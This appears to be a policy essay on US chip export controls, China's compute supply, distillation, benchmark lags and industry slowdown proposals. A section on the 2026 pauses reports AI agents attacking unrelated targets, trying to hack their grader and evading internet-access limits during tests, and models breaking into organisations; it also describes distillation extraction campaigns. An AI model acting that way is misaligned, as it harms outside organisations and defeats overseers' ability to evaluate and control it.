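Critics of the controls point to how quickly this is changing. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. Huawei says that its Ascend 960DT, a chip for training models, will be available in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. IFP had earlier written that Huawei planned no chip to match the H200 until the end of 2027, so supporters may have to revise their forecasts. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese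 SI Models* that Paul Triolo, a consultant who wants looser controls, expects the damage to vary by developer, with Moonshot and Alibaba among the more exposed. Lin adds that analysts think Huawei could fill part of the gap by 2027.

These claims are compatible with the supporters' numbers. Huawei's market share would rise if American chips disappeared from China, even if it made no more chips than before. A release date is also weak evidence of volume. But supporters' comparisons with Nvidia have a similar weakness, because 4 per cent of Nvidia's enormous output can still be a large part of what China has. IFP itself expects Chinese-made chips to total 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and to add 1.3 million in 2027, according to SANA's *الصين تلجأ إلى استئجار رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للالتفاف على القيود الأمريكية*, which relays an Australian report. If the 1.7 million includes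 the chips Huawei built with TSMC dies, more than half of the compute counted as domestic could have come from a Taiwanese factory.

The following estimates overlap and have different dates, so their sum is not a reliable total.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range | Estimate by | Method |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Legal purchases, to early 2026 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Company sales |
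| Huawei's stock of TSMC dies | 1 million | None given | Heim, April 2025 | Number of dies |
| Smuggled chips, to end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI, April 2026 | Known cases and grey-market sales, adjusted |
| Rented chips, 2026 | 1 million | 670,000–9 million, from a separate study | IFP, reported by ServerNews | Not reported |
| Chinese-made chips, to end of 2026 | 1.7 million | None given | IFP, reported by SANA | Not reported |

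### Would selling more chips slow Chinese ones?

Nvidia and David Sacks expect that selling chips to China will slow the development of Chinese substitutes, because developers would keep writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei would have fewer customers to pay for its next chip. On this view, denying China chips reduces its computing power now but increases it later.

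There is some evidence that American restrictions push Chinese companies toward domestic alternatives. Huawei developed its own phone operating system after restrictions in 2019 cut it off from Google's version of Android. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) says a shortage of compute forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models soon and preparing for further sanctions. A company that can buy Nvidia's chips has less reason to prepare. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that after the November rule Tencent considered moving up to half of its planned 2027 spending on Nvidia, at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion), to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes.

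But the Asia Society essay dates China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to 2014, eight years before the first broad controls, and says the government has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, much of it wastefully. Without the controls, the government would probably have kept subsidising chipmakers while private companies bought mostly from Nvidia. Huawei could also have hired TSMC to make its processors and bought memory chips from South Korea. Chinese-designed chips might then have been better and more plentiful than they are now, though Chinese factories would have made fewer of them.

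The dependence argument therefore applies only to finished chips. Selling China chipmaking machines or memory would help Huawei make more of its own chips. Triolo has proposed lifting the controls on memory chips. Because memory is Huawei's tightest bottleneck, this would probably speed up Chinese substitutes more than any other change. Someone who wants to keep China dependent on Nvidia should support strict controls on memory and chipmaking machines.

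Losing customers also does Huawei little harm while it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. In the short run, an H200 sold to Tencent mostly adds to China's compute. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that the January 2026 rule would have allowed the sale of about 890,000 H200s, each counted as one H100-equivalent. Those sales would leave China with less compute by the end of 2027 only if they cut that year's expected Chinese production of 1.3 million H100-equivalents by more than two-thirds, which is hard to believe.

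The calculation is closer over a longer period. If Chinese production doubled every year after 2027, it would total 9.1 million H100-equivalents over three years, and cutting that total by a tenth would offset the sale. An effect of that size is plausible, since Huawei would lose revenue and Chinese programmers would stay with CUDA. The dependence argument should therefore carry little weight for someone who expects AGI by 2028, and more for someone who expects a contest lasting decades.

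Beijing's behaviour is awkward for both sides of the debate over export controls. The United States banned the H20 in April 2025, and over the next three months smugglers sold Chinese buyers more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips. ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese companies also trained more models abroad. Much of the demand displaced by the ban therefore went to other American chips rather than to Huawei. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July, Beijing restricted imports. It later told companies to hold off buying the H200 as well, to protect Chinese chipmakers.

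Chinese officials evidently believe that American chips would hurt their own industry, which supports Nvidia's account of how dependence works. But a government that sees this danger can limit purchases to what its own chipmakers cannot supply, so China could use American chips to fill shortages without becoming dependent on them. Nvidia's policy would succeed only if Beijing misjudged its needs or gave in to companies that wanted better hardware. Beijing's limits, along with American controls, are also part of the reason China has so few legally purchased chips.

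### The size of the gap

The United States' lead in new compute is much larger if only Chinese-made chips are counted for China. SANA reports that IFP expects the United States to add more than 50 times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese chipmakers do. With Chinese chipmakers adding 1.3 million H100-equivalents, the United States would add more than 65 million. But IFP also expects China's compute to grow by 4.2 million H100-equivalents that year from all sources, including smuggling and renting, which would reduce the ratio to about 15. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of China's compute would come from American chips.

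IFP estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, including compute that the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes clear that this figure compares laboratories, although 80,000 Hours presents it as comparing the two countries. The gap between the countries is probably smaller.

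In April 2026 ChinaTalk compared its estimated range for China with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents for the whole world. The table uses those figures to compare China with all other countries combined, so the American lead is somewhat smaller than the ratios imply. The last column assumes that a quarter of China's compute is rented, that the November rule ends all of that rental, and that non-Chinese customers use those chips instead.

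| Estimate of China's compute | H100-equivalents, April 2026 | Rest of the world compared with China | The same, if all renting stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 1.8 million | 10 times | 14 times |
| Middle | 2.8 million | 6 times | 9 times |
| High | 4.8 million | 3 times | 5 times |

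## What a compute gap does to model capability

A model's capability doesn't fall in proportion to its developer's chips, because a laboratory with a tenth of its competitor's chips can train for longer, run fewer experiments, turn customers away or copy answers from the competitor's model. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, measure only some of the effects of these choices.

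### Four uses for the same chips

Developers use chips to train models, run experiments, generate training data and serve users. A shortage makes training runs smaller or slower, which eventually lowers benchmark scores or delays releases. The effect comes late, because a developer may have trained today's model on chips it bought a year or two ago.

Developers test ideas in small experimental runs before committing to a large one. A laboratory short of chips can test fewer ideas, so it makes fewer discoveries of its own, though it can copy many made elsewhere. Qian adds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese laboratories struggle to attract researchers from the United States, partly because a shortage of compute leaves them less free to experiment.

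Generating training data has become much more important. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Every attempt uses compute. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, took about 5 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and should take 55 per cent by late 2026. Over the same period, the share for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text, should fall from 67 per cent to 7 per cent. A chip shortage therefore harms post-training more than it used to, but a developer can also fill the gap in training data with answers from someone else's model.

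Users notice at once when a developer lacks the chips to serve them. According to the Asia Society essay, demand for Zhipu's coding product overwhelmed the company's servers after it released its GLM 4.7 model, and Zhipu capped new sign-ups at 20 per cent of their earlier daily level. DeepSeek's service also degrades often. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases because it lacks chips. These are good signs of scarcity, but export controls may not be the only cause. 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon also expects to be unable to meet its customers' demand for compute this year or next.

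Chinese developers can avoid some of the burden of serving users by releasing *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. Foreign companies then run the models on their own chips. The developer gains influence but gives up revenue, which is one reason China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### From a ratio of chips to a lag in months

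A simple model gives a rough idea of how long a delay to expect. Call a developer's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms its *effective compute*. Suppose that for both sides, compute grows by a factor of $c$ each year and efficiency by a factor of $a$, and that the follower has $k$ times less compute. The follower reaches the leader's present level after $T$ years, when its effective compute has grown $k$-fold:

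$$(c \times a)^T = k, \quad\text{so}\quad T = \frac{\ln k}{\ln (c \times a)}.$$

If the leader has 10 times as much compute as the follower, and compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold each year, the follower lags by $\ln 10 / \ln 15$ years, or about ten months. If the follower's compute stops growing, it must rely on efficiency gains alone and takes $\ln 10 / \ln 3$ years, or about 25 months, to reach the leader's present level.

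Estimates of efficiency growth vary a lot. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, says that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months, which makes algorithms 2.8 times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of up to 10 times a year. The table keeps compute growth at fivefold and also includes a 16-fold gap, IFP's estimate for the leading laboratories.

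| Yearly growth in efficiency | Lag, 10 times less compute | Same, if the follower's compute is frozen | Lag, 16 times less compute | Same, if the follower's compute is frozen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.8 times | 10 months | 27 months | 13 months | 32 months |
| 3 times | 10 months | 25 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 3.5 times | 10 months | 22 months | 12 months | 27 months |
| 10 times | 7 months | 12 months | 9 months | 14 months |

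The lag grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the gap. With fivefold and threefold annual growth, or 15-fold combined, each doubling of the gap adds only about three months, whether from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a longer lead of one to two years for 10 times as much compute. The formula produces that lead if effective compute grows only 3 to 10 times a year instead of 15.

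The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that both sides use equally good methods, and that they use the same share of their compute to develop models. If the follower learned each new method four months late, the ten-month lag would grow by about a month and a half. If it doubled the share of its compute used to develop models, the lag would shrink by three months, but it would have less compute left for its customers.

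A benchmark would not immediately show that a follower's compute supply had stopped growing. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was at the follower's level) from a forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's level). In the example above, on the day the follower's compute froze, the backward-looking gap would be ten months and the forward-looking gap 25 months. The backward-looking gap would then grow by about seven months a year. Published figures are nearly always backward-looking, because estimating the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

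### How far behind Chinese models are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, measures the gap with a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}.$$

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then uses them to see when American models reached the level of a Chinese one. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found a lag of about eight months (CAISI, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale and V4 Pro scored 800, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 would solve 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

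The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber skills and simulated attacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, use Epoch AI's general capabilities index and find that the lag grew slightly, from 3 months in October 2025 to 4. Under a stricter test, they find a lag of 6 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate for cyber skills, and CAISI (2026) has assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026.

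| Measured by | Models | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

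Some of these figures are for open-weight models and others for Chinese models. The groups overlap heavily because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, but figures for open-weight models leave out Chinese models whose parameters are private. For Chinese models in general, 80,000 Hours gives a lag of six and a half months, and CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites estimates of about seven months.

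The choice of benchmark matters even more. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as two-month-old American models. On the tests CAISI chose before seeing any results, it was close to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference comes mostly from tests that developers cannot see in advance. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a public set of science questions and GPT-5.5 scored 96, but on a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

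*How far behind are open models* finds a similar pattern across many tests, with public benchmarks understating the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers may train on material that resembles the public questions, deliberately or not. Private tests can also be unfair to open-weight models, because testers often run the models through outside companies that may set them up badly. CAISI checked for this by running V4 Pro on its own rented chips and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a faulty setup probably doesn't explain its estimate of an eight-month gap.

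The gap looks even smaller in percentages. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the best Chinese model 3 per cent behind, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The 3 per cent figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a public benchmark. But converting a difference in scores into months requires knowing how fast the leading score was rising. Scores near the top of a test also bunch together, even when the models differ a lot on harder tasks.

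The measured gap also depends on when models are released. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 scored about 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4, an American model released 3.4 months earlier. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was about nine points behind another American model even though it had matched GPT-5.4 within months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap that widens and narrows in cycles, which makes any single measurement a poor guide to the trend.

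Assessments of Moonshot's Kimi K3 changed in the week after its release in July 2026. The day after the release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the supposed American lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model's cyber skills well below those of the best American models. In 41 tests of writing programs that exploit flaws in Chrome's software, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious result possible. The best American models did so in an average of 20 tests. The assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber skills, so Kimi K3 may have been closer to the American models in other areas.

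CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag deserves more weight than the shorter general estimates, because it relies partly on private tests and a set of benchmarks chosen in advance. But it covers only one model, and two months later CAISI estimated a lag of about six months for GLM-5.2. A lag of six to eight months in general capability seems most likely for mid-2026, which is shorter than the 12 or 13 months that the simple model gives for a 16-fold compute gap.

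### What DeepSeek's efficiency shows

DeepSeek claimed to have trained the model that caused alarm in January 2025 for about $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Better algorithms are one possible explanation for the difference. Janet Egan, who wrote *Global Compute and National Security* for the Center for a New American Security, considers DeepSeek's results consistent with known trends. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer that matches a model 16 months later needs a quarter as much. At constant chip prices, a $6 million run would then match a $24 million run from 16 months earlier. The cost of a final run also leaves out the experiments that made it possible.

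Astral Codex Ten similarly finds no strong evidence that DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models use compute more efficiently than American ones. Low prices don't establish greater efficiency either. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, but Chinese developers are in a price war, so their prices may not reflect how much compute they use. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not think better methods had solved the shortage of compute. He said that money had never been an obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

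Efficiency gains also help the leader. Suppose DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the compute needed for training. Chinese developers can reach an existing level of capability with half the chips, while American developers can use the method on their much larger clusters to train more capable models than before. The ratio of effective compute stays the same, and so does the lag. A better method closes the gap only if the follower can keep it secret or the leader cannot use it.

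If efficiency growth speeds up each year, the lag in months shrinks. In the table of estimated lags, a tenfold compute gap causes a delay of ten months when efficiency triples each year and seven months when it grows tenfold. But the leader still has ten times as much effective compute, so those seven months contain as much progress as the ten did. The lag in months can therefore stay constant or even shrink while the gap in capability does not narrow.

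### Distillation

Distillation better explains the short lag. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers and, if possible, the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Doing it with an American competitor's model gives a developer training data that it would otherwise need many chips to produce, and also lets it benefit from the competitor's research.

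Anthropic has made a series of accusations about this in 2026:

- In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged over 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- In June, it blamed Alibaba for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a letter described by Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.
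- In September, it raised its figure for Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, as Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports. Anthropic said that the accounts all used the same fixed instruction to draw out Claude's reasoning, which is why it attributed them to a single operation.

The last two figures cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. All the figures are Anthropic's own claims, and it has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency gave the company some support in September, when they named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically extracted capabilities from American models since 2024. But neither the accusations nor the number of exchanges shows how much better the Chinese models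 became.

80,000 Hours cites an IFP estimate that distillation closes about half of the gap between American and Chinese models, equivalent to giving Chinese developers four times as many chips. In the simple model, quadrupling the follower's compute would also halve the lag, from 12 months to six, by cutting a 16-fold compute gap to fourfold. That is close to the measured lag. This agreement supports the model only if IFP measured the effect of distillation directly. If IFP instead credited distillation with whatever difference the compute gap left unexplained, the figures would match by construction. Smuggled chips, published research and a greater concentration on training could also account for some of that difference.

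Distillation is most useful to a follower, because a model that only imitates another is unlikely to surpass it by much. Distillation also requires continued access to the stronger model. American companies could try to block suspicious accounts or hide their models' reasoning, but Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is pessimistic about stopping distillation. A company that sells answers to millions of people cannot easily tell which of them are collecting the answers for training.

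### Does a short lag mean that the controls failed?

China's lag should be compared with the lag it would have had without controls. Astral Codex Ten cites an IFP projection that allowing sales of much better chips to China would have reduced the American advantage in new compute in 2026 from 10 to 30 times to about 2 times. In the simple model, a twofold gap causes a lag of three months and a tenfold gap causes a lag of ten months. Controls that widened the gap from twofold to tenfold would therefore have delayed Chinese developers by about seven months, even if distillation later hid some of the effect.

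American chips that Chinese developers bought earlier, rented or smuggled also shorten the lag. A good model trained on them shows that the restrictions had gaps, but it doesn't show that compute is unimportant. The trouble Chinese companies take to get American chips suggests that they consider compute very important.

This defence of the controls could fit almost any result, so supporters should say what would count as evidence against the controls. A natural test is whether the lag grows as the compute gap widens. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose by a month between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's estimate for cyber skills fell by two or three months. Neither change is very informative, because doubling the compute gap should add only about three months to the lag, and results from different tests of the same period already differ by that much.

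The next two years should better test how much compute matters to model quality. CFR suggests the gap may be widening because American companies are using AI to speed up their research. Ahmed reports in late November 2026 that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. If China's share of the world's compute falls sharply and distillation becomes much harder, but Chinese models still lag by about six months on private tests through 2028, compute will look much less important to model quality than supporters of denial believe. Denial could still limit how many copies of those models China can run.

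### Weapons that need few chips

Even if compute determines how capable a frontier model is, it may be a poor guide to how dangerous an AI system is. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that US policy wrongly treats the compute used to train large language models as a measure of national security risk. A weapon often needs a small model that does one thing well.

Their best example comes from Ukraine, whose army uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer that they describe as about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. If that ratio refers to arithmetic speed, the Orin has a TPP of about 1,100, which is below both limits in the American chip rules. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American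 and allied destroyers. Controls on data-centre chips would do little to stop either kind of system.

Gupta and Reddie also point out that Chinese companies trained strong language models on chips that complied with the rules. This example is less convincing, because it could equally mean the limits were too loose, as BIS concluded when it tightened them in 2023. Gupta and Reddie propose replacing compute limits with regularly updated tests of what AI systems can do. Such tests would work well for models that a government can examine, but a rival is unlikely to submit its targeting software. Much of the appeal of chip controls is that officials can count and license chips before anyone builds a weapon.

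Supporters of denial can reply that large-scale use needs many chips even when running a single copy of a model doesn't. An army might want to use AI to analyse a whole country's communications, or to run thousands of agents that plan operations and write software. A chip shortage would limit this work as it limits Zhipu's sales. The reply applies to tasks that require constant use of a large model, but it applies much less to a drone that carries its own small computer.

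It is also weaker for cyberattacks than it first appears. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated corporate network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so 10,000 attempts would cost less than half a million dollars. The joint British and American assessment found that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 88 per cent. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and in a real network the early failures might warn the victim. But an attacker with a weaker model and a modest number of chips can keep trying if the target isn't monitoring its network.

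## Is a lead over China used to make AI safer?

Some supporters of compute denial want a lead over China mainly because it would give American developers time to make AI safe. They argue that if Chinese competitors were far behind, an American company could test its models for longer, learn more about controlling them and hold back any that seemed dangerous. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed", and that his worry was about a race between equally matched countries. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic adds that democracies in the lead can shape the rules and norms for AI.

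But a company that slows down could lose customers and investors to its American competitors, which the chip controls don't restrict, long before a Chinese developer catches up.

### Competition among American developers

Epoch AI has tracked which model scores highest on its capabilities index since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 stayed first for about a year. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, the top model changed 17 times. The median model stayed first for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Every leading model since 2023 has been American. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and always by at least four.

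A company can stay ahead for longer than seven weeks by replacing its own model. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro took first place from the company's own GPT-5.3 Codex. But the margins between the leading companies are small. In mid-June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference well within the index's margin of error. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, among the best Chinese models at the time, scored 153.2, about eight points behind both.

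### What companies have promised

Anthropic promised in an earlier version of its safety policy to stop developing a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the February 2026 version, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Other companies' safety frameworks allow them to adjust their safeguards in response to rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

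These conditions have a sensible purpose, because if one company stops while the others continue, another company will still build the dangerous model, and the most careful developer will have less influence over it. But when several companies have such clauses, a lapse by one allows all the others to lower their standards. A promise to pause only with a significant lead also rarely applies when the top two models are nearly tied.

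### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

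Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, after its agents again got around limits on their internet access. Anthropic announced two further measures in November.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
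| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking skills, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it could detect misuse better |

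Competitors showed little sign of slowing down in response. While OpenAI was holding back a new model in the autumn, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released two models on 9 November. Release dates are imperfect evidence, because these companies may have trained the models before the pauses began.

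Anthropic delayed its next model from November to January as a precaution, not in response to an incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company said it would use the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It also began holding any model that advances the frontier for 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued during the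 delay.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it alone will decide when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where it warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real, but it is much harder to establish whether the delay made the model any safer.

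Anthropic may have given up more time earlier in the year. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, a company did give up part of its lead to be cautious, but that lead seems to have been over American competitors rather than China.

### Calls to slow down together

If every American company slowed down at once, none of them would lose ground to another. At the end of July 2026 a public letter called for "pacing the frontier", and Amodei used the same phrase for his September essay. He proposed three steps:

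1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The second step may need the government's help, because competitors that agree to limit what they develop can break antitrust law. The step also requires a way to measure progress. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he preferred "pacing" to "pausing" as a goal.

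Amodei also wanted to slow China down. He called for restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. The two requests are compatible if the lead comes from holding China back and American companies then use some of it to proceed more cautiously. This is the clearest version of the premise that compute denial gives developers time to make AI safer.

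However, Amodei wants more time than the present lead provides. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers closely and copy what works. If American companies took a year longer to reach a critical level and China's progress did not slow, China would get there about five or six months before them. If China lost all the benefit of following them, it would get there a month or two after them. With a two-year delay, China would be first in either case. A slowdown of that length therefore requires either restraint by China or a longer lead, which chip controls might provide.

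The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the essay. Sam Altman said he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and OpenAI made the same commitment on outside evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had disagreed with talk of a slowdown two days before the essay appeared.

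Neither government welcomed the proposal. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that President Trump dismissed it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state-backed newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI. Amodei considers chip controls necessary for a safe slowdown, but they gave the newspaper a reason to dismiss the slowdown.

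On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so a company that thought its competitors were cheating could ignore it without breaking the law.

By early December, the first of Amodei's steps had made the most progress. Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The blogger thezvi thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The second step was still not legally required. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next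 generation. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, doubts that companies competing for market share and investment can restrain themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei may be sincere but notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in his newsletter that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei partly concedes the point in his November essay, where he asks for legal powers to stop companies from training or releasing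 unsafe models.

### What safety rules would cost

Opponents of such laws say that they would hand the lead to China. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he accepts that national security matters and asks whether giving up safety rules would improve it. He argues that it would do so only if three assumptions were true:

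- Moving faster produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread within months, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.
- Regulation slows developers down a lot. He argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty.
- A country that gains speed this way ends up safer. He thinks deregulation would instead make it easier to spread disinformation, build biological weapons and deploy AGI that nobody can control.

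Abiri's evidence for his first reply is shaky. Percentage gaps in benchmark scores are a poor measure of how many months China is behind, and the American lead has lasted since 2023 even though China copies individual advances quickly. His second reply draws heavily on research into environmental rules, which may not apply well to AI. His third is stronger, since a country gains little from being first to build an AI that it cannot control, but this does not justify keeping rules that do little for safety.

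Several states have regulated the largest developers despite the race argument. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover measures such as publishing safety policies, testing for dangerous abilities, reporting serious problems to the government and protecting whistleblowers. California's law took effect in 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also passed a law in 2026.

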